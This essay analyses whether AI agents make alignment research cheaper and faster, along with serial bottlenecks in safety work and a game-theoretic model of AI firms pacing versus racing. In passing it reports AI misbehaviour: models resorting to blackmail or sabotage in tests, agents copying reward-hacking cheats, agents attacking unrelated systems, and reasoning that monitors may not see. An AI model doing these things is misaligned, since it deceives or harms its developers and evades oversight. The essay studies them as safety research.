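| Deception | Says things it knows are false when under pressure | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with harmful requests in disguise | 67% | 1.8× |
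| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secretive actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% | 2× |
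| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's opinion | 26% | 2× |

The agents mostly refined methods from the research literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The winning method for reducing deception trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave to a neutral question. It also used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so the model learned to correct falsehoods instead of contradicting everything.

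For each failure, Chen and colleagues held back one benchmark from the agents. The agents' top method beat the original model on all ten. The methods also improved behavior in almost every comparison using Petri, the automated auditor, and they still worked on the larger models, though these had at most 14 billion parameters. In separate week-long runs, agents reduced all ten failures together in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters.

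The effect on general capability is less clear. The study rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, math or ability to follow detailed instructions. Knowledge and math mostly held up, although math fell by 10 percentage points in the model trained against reward hacking. Instruction-following fell in all ten models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten scores would be unlikely to fall by chance, so the training probably does make models somewhat worse at following instructions.

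Chen and colleagues also tested whether a model could align a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic calls this roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual alignment procedure. That comparison favors Sonnet 5, because it only had to improve the ten behaviors that Petri was scoring.

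### Why the agents beat the researchers

The 28 human researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen and colleagues trained models using these ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods.

For each of the seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero. But the human researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best. Some of those methods will have scored well through luck.

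On deception, the best human idea and the agents' winning method were much the same, as both trained the model to stick to its own honest answers under pressure. In 30 runs, giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. So the agents probably won mainly because they could test and refine their ideas, which a human team could also do, but much more slowly.

### What a percentage point costs

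Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees. An hour of agent labor was therefore almost 40 times cheaper. But agents may need many more hours to make the same progress, so a fairer comparison is the cost of closing one percentage point of the safety gap.

Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960. I assume an H200 costs $4 an hour, so training each method for half an hour adds about $300 to $440. A human idea costs up to $1,200. For the human figures below, I assume that a developer buys every idea submitted for a failure and uses the best one.

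| Failure | Gap closed by agents | Gap closed by best human idea | Agents' cost per point | People's cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 82% | 68% | $16 | $106 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 10% | $19 | $840 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% | $54 | $400 |

On these figures, agents were about seven times cheaper for deception and sycophancy, and 44 times cheaper for jailbreaks. Their cost advantage was smaller in the weak-to-strong experiment. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days at the same $150 an hour, their seven days cost $16,800, or $730 per point. The agents started with the researchers' methods, so it seems fair to credit them only with the further 74 points they gained. Those points cost $243 each, about a third of what the researchers' points cost.

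These estimates leave out the work of building the tests, which includes choosing benchmarks, inspecting examples and model responses by hand, and setting up the system that runs the agents. Suppose building the deception tests takes one person two weeks and costs $12,000. Human researchers would need the same tests, so the cost per point would rise to $162 for agents and $282 for people. The agents' cost advantage would fall from a factor of seven to less than two, although it would grow again if developers reused the tests.

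The agents also benefited from years of published human research at no charge. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%, though they tried this only once. The safety value of a percentage point on a benchmark also varies. Stopping a small chatbot from flattering users does much less to prevent a disaster than making a very capable system honest.

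### Failures without a benchmark

The cost comparison would mean little if the methods improved only test scores. Chen and colleagues checked this by having agents optimize for a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. They got similar results with jailbreaks. Optimizing for several benchmarks at once helped a lot, but some of the gains may still have been superficial. In the Petri audit for deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well as the winner.

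*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a more worrying example from Anthropic's alignment training. Older Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional test scenarios designed to tempt them. Training a model on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced misbehavior on the test from 22% to 15%. Using examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misbehavior in broader audits that the researchers had kept separate.

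The researchers got better results by training the model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas. This reduced misbehavior on the test just as much with about a twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better in a broader audit. In another experiment, training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

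Both approaches cut misbehavior to about 1% on the original test, so an agent that could see only that test might have settled for the first. It might not have thought of the second, since the agents in the August study tended to stay close to the dominant published method. When Chen and colleagues rejected unoriginal proposals to push the agents further, the winning method did much better in the Petri audit for power seeking but worse in the one for sycophancy.

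Later training could also undo the gains, which Chen and colleagues didn't test for. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but this training was itself meant to make the model less harmful. Training a model to finish difficult tasks by any means would be a harder test.

Lindsey (2026), who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside AI models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly. For example, attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior in only a narrow range of situations. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some training generalized and some didn't. They used a second set of tests to tell which was which. Developers can't run such tests for a failure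 that nobody has thought to measure, so I would give automated research little credit for preventing those failures until there is better evidence.

### Agents that copy one another's cheating

A developer with cheap labor might use thousands of agents and hope that they catch one another's mistakes. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how cheating spreads in such groups, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, but one test was faulty, so correct code would fail it. They were told not to write code just to pass that test.

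When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. When Vaid planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but stayed at 12% if honest agents warned the others about the faulty test.

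Anthropic's automated researchers also share code and scores on a forum. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from one run, the agents closed 17% of the sycophancy gap, down from 23%. But the forum could spread a cheat that got past the monitor. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the winning methods involved cheating.

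Starting each attempt in a fresh session may have reduced cheating. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a cheat accepted were much more likely to cheat on their next problem, but this effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes.

Vaid's setup was also harsher than most research, because honest agents could never pass every test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a good record in one setting may not carry over to another.

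Monitoring may become harder as models improve. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating in the August study because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A developer using such models as researchers might have to spend more on checking their work, even as the work gets cheaper.

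### Which part of the tax has fallen

The clearest saving is in labor. For failures with good benchmarks, agents found better methods at 1/44 to 1/3 of what human research cost, excluding the cost of building the tests. A tenfold fall in the cost of this kind of labor is therefore plausible. A fall that large is much less plausible for safety work as a whole, because people still have to decide what to measure, and Carlsmith doubts that they can easily judge automated research on questions with no clear score.

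The other parts of the alignment tax have changed less. Agents use more computing power than people would because they try so many methods, though half an hour on one chip costs little. These experiments don't show that alignment now reduces performance less than it used to, and the consistent drops in instruction-following suggest that it still reduces performance somewhat.

Some tasks now take less time. Sonnet 5 built its training data from templates and public datasets, so it didn't need to wait for human comparisons, as Leike's team did during its months of work on GPT-3. In 60 hours, it came close to the released model's score on ten failures. Agents can work this quickly when a failure shows up in a short conversation and a training run takes half an hour. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an AI system has worked for days, because the agents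 would need many long runs to observe them.

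## Safety work that takes time however cheap the labor

If an agent misbehaves only in its third week of work, researchers have to run it into the third week to see the misbehavior, and adding researchers won't make that happen sooner. Extra workers shorten a job only if they can divide it up. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, which *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) summarizes as a hard upper bound on the speedup from working in parallel. If three months of a ten-month safety program have to happen in sequence, the program will take at least three months, however many workers are added.

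Faster workers can finish a series of thinking steps sooner, even if they can't divide the steps among themselves, but they can't make a training run finish earlier. So the time the work still takes depends on how much of it is thinking and how much is waiting.

### Research that has to happen in order

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that alignment involves too much sequential work for a late rush to succeed. The example in *a note about differential technological development* supposes that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year chunks. The other 100 form four chunks that can run at the same time but each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Bringing AGI two years closer would leave too little time to finish, even if all 900 years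 of the parallel work were completed in exchange.

Soares thinks that studying how an AI behaves is fairly easy to divide, because many people can make observations at once, but that finding the right concepts is much harder to divide. General relativity, for example, probably needed one person, Einstein, to spend years rethinking the subject. Fields also tend to develop around slightly wrong ideas until a new generation knows enough to see the problem and is young enough to try something else. If alignment research has to go through that cycle three times, it is unlikely to do so in five years.

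Soares was answering people who advance AI capabilities because they expect alignment to be easier once there is a dangerous AI to study. Far more researchers would work on alignment then, but they would have few calendar years left. The same objection applies to a plan to run a million automated researchers in the last few months before superintelligence.

One commenter pointed out that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers in wartime have made much faster progress when more people joined. Another replied that nobody yet knows what solving alignment would involve, so the problem isn't ready for that kind of effort. Both could be right about different parts of the field, since some safety work, such as reducing a known failure on a benchmark, is already close to engineering.

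The best reply to Soares is that AI researchers may also think faster. At 50 times human speed, thinking that would take a human 25 years takes six months. Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland (2025) defend such large speedups in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They imagine an AI company with the same total computing power as a normal one, but only a week to do a year's research, a fifth of the staff, and nobody better than today's median researcher. Most people would expect it to achieve far less. By the same reasoning, a company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best humans and 50 times as fast, should achieve far more than a normal one. Their best guess is that its algorithms would improve about 20 times as fast as a normal company's.

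Working faster shortens the thinking in a research project but doesn't make long computations finish sooner. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore any advantage in running such computations. The fast company would do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year, but to finish a five-year training run in a tenth of a year, it would need to spread the run over 50 times as many chips.

They also assume that AI researchers think as differently from one another as people do. Soares's new generation is useful because it sees the problem differently, but copies of one model may all be stuck on the same idea. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives shared weights and training data as reasons to expect AI researchers to make the same mistakes. A developer could train a different model to get a fresh view, but would have to wait for the training to finish.

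In 2023, Lukas Finnveden estimated how much thinking AI could do during a short pause. His figures are best treated as an illustration from that time. He imagined a careful group of developers that stops advancing capabilities and uses the computers that trained its latest model to run copies of it on alignment research. An earlier post, *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, had estimated that such computers could produce about 20 million tokens per second. Finnveden assumed that each copy would produce 50 tokens per second, and that ten copies producing ten tokens each would equal one second of a researcher's work.

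Each team of ten copies would then think five times as fast as a person and work three times as many hours a day. Finnveden concluded that each month of the pause would yield 15 months of work from 15,000 researchers. But his inputs give about 40,000 researchers, because 20 million tokens per second is enough for 400,000 copies.

The 15 months matter more to Soares's argument than the number of researchers. At that speed, one of the 25-year chunks would take 20 months, so even a six-month lead spent entirely on alignment would cover less than a third of it. Finnveden admitted that he more or less made up the figure of 100 tokens per researcher-second. He also warned that human supervisors could delay all the work because they are few or think slowly.

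### Waiting for experiments

Training runs in Anthropic's August experiment took half an hour, but other research involves longer waits. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an AI agent worked on neural network design and completed about 130 substantial training runs. The median run took about two and a half hours, but the full tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images, took several days.

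More agents can run more experiments at once. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten agents completed about 18 trials an hour, roughly eight times as many as one agent. The speedup was less than tenfold because the agents shared chips, a queue and a file of results.

Each experiment takes just as long when labor is cheap, and an agent can't learn from a result until it arrives. Suppose a project needs 20 experiments, each building on the last. If each takes two and a half hours, the project needs at least 50 hours. If each takes three days, it needs at least two months. Better researchers might need fewer experiments, but adding researchers wouldn't let the project start one experiment before the previous one finishes.

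Researchers disagree about how far cheap labor can make up for a shortage of experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labor can replace computing power. They found that labor replaces it easily in their main model, but barely at all in a second model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. The answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which can't be determined from the data. A commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's post asked whether any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have produced today's reasoning models.

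AI research already uses a lot of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers.

Safety researchers can study many failures in small models, so limited computing power may slow them less than it slows capability researchers. But Carlsmith notes that researchers would have to test different kinds of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, if it turned out to produce models that secretly work against their developers. Those experiments could need a great deal of computing power.

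Full-size training runs are also getting longer. Epoch AI finds that the time spent training frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that a run longer than about nine months is a waste, because a developer that started later could use better chips and algorithms. It expects the longest runs to reach this limit around 2027. A safety problem that forces a developer to repeat such a run could delay it by most of a year. But careless developers have to wait for their training runs too, so long runs don't necessarily put careful developers further behind.

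### Watching a model in use

Some failures appear only after a model has been working for a while. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum wait before a company can use a new model for its own work. The wait would start at 10 days and might eventually rise to 90. More capable models have problems that short tests tend to miss, such as those that emerge when many agents work together, when a task is very long, or when a model remembers earlier sessions.

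Running many copies of an agent helps to find rare failures. If an agent does something dangerous once in every 1,000 days of work, 1,000 copies should do it about once a day between them. But if a problem develops only after an agent has built up a month of memories, 1,000 copies will still take a month to show it. A faster agent may show the problem sooner, unless much of its month is spent waiting for people to reply.

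Even watching for longer doesn't give developers the evidence they most need. In most fields, people find their mistakes when later experiments or real-world results contradict them. Most physicists once believed in the ether, an invisible substance that was supposed to carry light, but gave it up after experiments and Einstein's work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that alignment researchers can't rely on this process, because they can't safely put a very capable AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to test it in other ways and judge how much the results show.

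### Checking the results

How long that judgment takes depends on the research. In his 2025 essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds:

- **"Number go up" research** has a clear score, such as how often a model flatters its user.
- **Normal science** needs more judgment, but researchers can settle most disagreements with further experiments or, sometimes, mathematical proof. Carlsmith puts much of alignment research here, including much of the work on what happens inside models.
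- **Conceptual research** includes identifying new dangers and deciding whether a whole safety plan makes sense. People can check it only by thinking and arguing about it.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two, since scientists have a good record of telling good experimental work from bad. He is more worried about conceptual research, because people disagree about philosophy and politics for a very long time without resolving much. AI systems could produce conceptual work without waiting for experiments, so it may arrive quickly and then take people a long time to check.

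Soares's concern is different. He uses general relativity as an example of work that took years to think of. Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research in his sense, because it made predictions that people could test. An idea can be slow to find but quick to check, and fast AI researchers would help most with ideas of that kind.

Carlsmith also has a plan for the conceptual part. Developers would first automate experimental research, then use huge amounts of it to improve how people check everything else. For example, AI researchers could test whether people reach better conclusions after listening to two AIs debate a question. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher without major ideas they can't test. But he expects that getting to a safe superintelligence will require such ideas, and he thinks extra time will still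 be extremely valuable after automation.

People also have to choose what to measure. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) suggests that automating the tasks with clear scores would free researchers to do this. But some important questions are hard to turn into a score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues more broadly that if AI labor in AI research grows much faster than human labor and can't do every part of the work, each addition of AI labor is worth less.

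Human review doesn't have to stop the research. Carlsmith suggests that agents could keep working while people read their work, with the reviewers stepping in only when they see a problem. The short papers that Chen and colleagues required make such review easier, since their agents tried far too many methods for people to check by rerunning them.

Waiting is harder to avoid when someone has to decide whether a model is safe enough to use. Suppose ten tests all suggest that it is, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 10%. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, and somebody has to work out how much the ten have in common. A developer that skipped this step or left it to an AI would be trusting a judgment that nobody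 had checked.

### Work that can't start without the model

Researchers can prepare tests in advance, but they can't find out how a model behaves until it exists. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a plan in which each generation of AI, once it has passed its own assessment, helps to assess the next. If each assessment takes at least a month, assessing five generations takes at least five months, even with unlimited labor.

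The plan relies on small steps between generations, so that each model is capable enough to study the next one. But smaller steps mean more assessments. A developer that wants to go faster has to either take larger steps, which makes each assessment less trustworthy, or spend less time on each assessment.

### How faster labor can make the speed penalty worse

Capability work has fixed delays too, and whether automation helps a careful developer catch up depends on how those delays compare with the ones in safety work. In an example with invented numbers, a careless developer needs 10 months to build a system, of which 8 are labor and 2 are waiting that nobody can shorten. A careful developer spends another 10 months on safety, with 7 of labor and 3 of waiting. The careful developer therefore takes 20 months instead of 10, a speed penalty of 2.0.

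Now let AI speed up the labor:

| | Careless developer | Time added by safety | Careful developer | Speed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's labor | 10 months | 10 months | 20 months | 2.0 |
| All labor 10 times faster | 2.8 months | 3.7 months | 6.5 months | 2.3 |
| All labor 100 times faster | 2.1 months | 3.1 months | 5.2 months | 2.5 |
| Only safety labor 100 times faster | 10 months | 3.1 months | 13.1 months | 1.3 |

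When all labor becomes 100 times faster, the safety delay falls by more than two thirds, but the speed penalty rises from 2.0 to about 2.5. Waiting makes up 30% of safety work and only 20% of capability work, so the careless developer saves a larger share of its time than the careful one. With extremely fast labor, only the waiting is left, and the penalty approaches the ratio of the two developers' waiting times, (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5.

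The penalty would fall if capability work involved more waiting. Suppose it still takes 10 months, but 4 of those are spent waiting. The same hundredfold speedup then lowers the penalty from 2.0 to 1.8. Very long training runs would have this effect, so the example may overstate the penalty for developers that need a new long run for every system. The example fits better if developers can get most of their improvements from shorter training on top of an existing model.

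The ratio matters most when developers start level and can all use the same AI labor. It also matters when they build one system after another. With today's labor, the 10-month safety delay gives a careless rival time to build one more system. Labor 100 times faster cuts the delay to 3.1 months, but the rival can build almost one and a half systems in that time. In the short race of the evolutionary model, safety spreads only if the chance of disaster exceeds 83% when the penalty is 2.0, or 87% when it is 2.5.

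The length of the delay in months matters more when something outside the race sets the deadline. For example, a rival might be waiting for a power plant to open in six months. A careful developer that starts now would finish too late if safety added 10 months, but would finish in time if the whole project took five. A government deciding whether to require the safety work might also care more about the delay in months, since it is easier to ask the public to wait three months for a better medicine than ten.

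### Parallel work, reuse and a long lead

A careful developer can avoid much of the delay by doing safety work while it builds the system. If it could do all of its safety work this way, with labor 100 times faster, it would finish in 3.1 months instead of 5.2, and the speed penalty would be 1.5.

Starting tests early also has safety benefits. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and assess risks continuously. annawang's proposal would similarly let a company keep training a model during the waiting period, as long as it didn't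 use the model for other work.

But faster capability work leaves less time to do safety work alongside it. With today's labor, a developer that did everything in parallel would finish both kinds of work in 10 months, with no speed penalty. With labor 100 times faster, it would finish capability work after 2.1 months and still have a month of safety work left. It also couldn't start any safety work that requires the finished model until the capability work was done.

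Reusing safety methods would also help. If two of the three months of waiting go into developing methods that work on the next model too, safety work adds only about one month for that model, and the penalty again falls to 1.5. The methods in the August study did carry over to larger models. But the longer paper on that study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), notes that researchers have to adapt the benchmarks for each model, because the old tasks are too easy for more capable models. And as Leike warned, old techniques may stop working on much more capable models.

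A careful developer could also win by starting far enough ahead. If faster labor cuts its safety delay from 10 months to three, a six-month lead becomes long enough. But the lead shrinks too if the rival gets the same AI labor. Suppose the rival is six months behind because it still has to do work that the leader has finished, and that work is the usual 80% labor and 20% waiting. With labor 100 times faster, the rival can catch up in about five weeks. To finish first, the careful developer would need a lead of about 15 months at today's speeds, up from 10 months before the speedup.

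Real leads are probably shorter than that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that models anyone can download were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The leading companies are closer to one another. Six months would be plenty in this example if the leader alone had fast AI labor. But the leader would have to keep both the labor and the model to itself, and Finnveden warned that a rival that stole the model would eliminate the lead at once.

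## How fast safety must advance before rivals slow down

A careful developer doesn't need a long lead if its rival slows down too. In 2026, a growing number of people in the AI industry said they wanted everyone to slow down together. Fortune (2026) reported that the early signatories of July's *Pacing the Frontier* statement included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. The signatories didn't ask for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

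In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Two days later, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of other large AI companies were joining the call. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) names Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among those who responded favorably. Karpf also asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that the company calling for restraint is currently winning the race.

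These calls prompted the economists Fudenberg and Koh to ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), they found that this depends heavily on how fast safety advances.

### Two firms and a rising threshold

In the model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm at full speed gains one unit of capability per unit of time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's readiness, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

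There is no danger as long as the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, a disaster could happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger right away, because the system already built stays above the threshold until safety catches up.

Each unit of capability that a firm gains multiplies its own profit by e^α and divides its rival's by e^β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. In the example below, α is 2 and β is 1, so each unit multiplies the firm's own profit by 7.4 and divides its rival's by 2.7. Development itself costs nothing.

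Pacing means staying on the threshold and advancing at speed g, with no risk. To see when firms would choose pacing, suppose the hazard has the same value λ at any distance above the threshold.

If both firms race instead of pacing, each moves faster by 1 − g, so their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), but they lose expected profit at the rate λ. Both are therefore better off pacing if λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β).

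A firm slightly ahead of a rival that will race regardless can slow to speed g and avoid the danger while it is still in front. But the rival's progress hurts the firm equally whether or not the firm slows down, so a firm that slows down loses the full (1 − g)α in growth. It gains from slowing down only if λ is above (1 − g)α.

Fudenberg and Koh show that these two cutoffs separate three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
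- If λ is between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

They mostly consider strategies in which a firm's speed depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold.

With a hazard of 0.9, which gives a 59% chance of disaster in one unit of time, the cases look like this:

| Speed of safety (g) | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff | Equilibria |
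|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.9 | Racing only |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.4 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | Pacing only |

The changes occur at g = 0.1 and g = 0.55. Faster safety progress favors pacing because a firm that paces gives up less growth. Racing is 20 times as fast as pacing at g = 0.05, but 1.7 times as fast at g = 0.6.

This result is more encouraging than that of the short race in the evolutionary model, where a careful developer lost everything to a slightly faster rival. Here the slower firm keeps earning, and it can speed up again if its rival does.

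Cheap labor can raise g only to the extent that a labor shortage is holding safety back. If 30% of safety work is waiting, as in the earlier example, even unlimited labor makes safety advance only 3.3 times as fast. If g started at 0.15, it could rise only to 0.5, which is below 0.55, so racing would still be an equilibrium.

Safety research that raises the threshold faster favors pacing, but research that makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold favors racing. Suppose g is 0.5 and researchers cut the hazard from 0.9 to 0.45. Pacing is then no longer an equilibrium, so firms that had been pacing with no risk would start racing and face a 36% chance of disaster in the first unit of time. Stafford and colleagues found a similar jump among states that had been holding back.

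### Restraint that depends on the rival

When both equilibria exist, faster safety progress has made restraint possible, but the firms may still race. Suppose g is 0.5, the hazard is 0.9 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. Two firms tied at the threshold would both prefer to pace, because each expects total profits worth 0.40 if they pace and 0.345 if they race, measured relative to its current profit.

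Now suppose one firm is on the threshold and the other is 0.1 units behind. If the leader slows down to speed g, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. What the leader gets depends on what happens next:

| The leader's choice | What the follower does once level | Leader's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Paces too | 0.370 |
| Slow down, then race once level | Keeps racing | 0.340 |
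| Race from the start | Never catches up | 0.345 |

A leader that trusts its rival to slow down gains about 7% by pacing if the rival does slow down, and loses about 1.5% if the rival doesn't. Cheap safety labor doesn't help the leader predict whether its rival will slow down.

Each firm could pace for as long as the other does and threaten to race forever if the other breaks away. The threat is believable in this middle region because racing is an equilibrium, so carrying out the threat would be in a firm's own interest. Fudenberg and Koh show that this arrangement works for a wide range of profit formulas, provided the hazard has a low enough ceiling and both firms always prefer pacing to racing.

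In the model's pacing equilibrium, the leader has to let the follower keep racing until it catches up, so a leader that paces voluntarily loses its lead. Amodei hopes that coordinated pacing would let developers keep their commercial advantage, but in this model keeping the lead would require some other arrangement, such as a common rule that also limits the follower.

Firms may also slow down too late. If their systems are already far above the threshold, waiting for safety means a long period of lost growth while the danger continues. In the example, two firms that are level wait only if they are within about 0.06 units of the threshold when g = 0.5, or within 0.21 units when g = 0.9. Beyond that distance they race, even if pacing would have been the only equilibrium had they started on the threshold. Faster safety progress therefore lets firms slow down later, but they still have to do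 so before the gap gets too large.

### When the danger grows with the gap

A constant hazard means that going slightly above the threshold is as dangerous as going far above it. It may be more realistic for the danger to start near zero and grow as capability pulls further ahead. If it rises in a straight line, the hazard at distance D above the threshold is κD, where κ is the slope. With α, β and the discount rate as before, the cutoffs for κ are:

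| Speed of safety (g) | Pacing is an equilibrium if κ is at least | Racing is an equilibrium if κ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 3.7 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Near 1 | 2 | 4 |

If κ is 3, pacing becomes an equilibrium once g reaches a little under 0.5, but racing remains one too, however close g gets to 1. If κ is below 2, pacing is never an equilibrium.

Raising g reduces the reward for racing. It also reduces the danger if the hazard is rising, but not if it is constant. When safety advances almost as fast as the firms, they gain little by racing, but they also move away from the threshold so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up. Near g = 1, the reward and the danger shrink in the same proportion, so the balance between them stays the same.

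A race of this kind is still much safer when g is high. With κ = 3, two firms that start racing from the threshold have a 53% chance of disaster in the first unit of time if g is 0.5, 14% if it is 0.9, and 1.5% if it is 0.99. If they never stop, disaster is eventually almost certain in all three cases, but when safety advances faster, the firms or a government have more time to change course.

### When AI doubles both speeds

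Fudenberg and Koh fix the firms' top speed at 1, but AI labor could raise both that speed and the speed of safety. The following results, which they don't derive, come from changing the units in their model.

The earlier example had a constant hazard of 0.9 per unit of time, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. If AI doubles both speeds, firms can advance at up to 2 and the threshold rises at 1. Safety still moves half as fast as a racing firm, so g doesn't change. But each unit of progress takes half as long, so the hazard per unit of progress falls from 0.9 to 0.45. The cutoffs are still 0.5 and 1, so the example moves from the middle region, where pacing was possible, to racing only.

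Racing has become more tempting because it now puts a firm ahead of a pacing rival twice as quickly, while each month above the threshold is no more dangerous than before. In general, the firms' choices depend on the difference between the two speeds instead of their ratio. With these numbers, pacing is possible if the difference is at most 0.9, and racing is ruled out if it is below 0.45:

| Top speed of capability | Speed of safety | Difference | Equilibria |
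|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Racing and pacing |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Pacing only |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Racing only |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Racing and pacing |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | Pacing only |

If only safety speeds up, it has to become just over 10% faster to rule out racing. If top speed also doubles, safety has to become more than three times as fast. Safety research therefore has to speed up by more than capability research even to keep the firms' incentives the same. In the static model of Jensen and colleagues, by contrast, equal gains could leave the risk unchanged.

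The discount rate per unit of progress also halves, from 3 to 1.5, but this doesn't affect the cutoffs when the hazard is constant. The calculation can't go much further, because if both speeds tripled, profits in a race would grow as fast as the firms discount them, which the model rules out.

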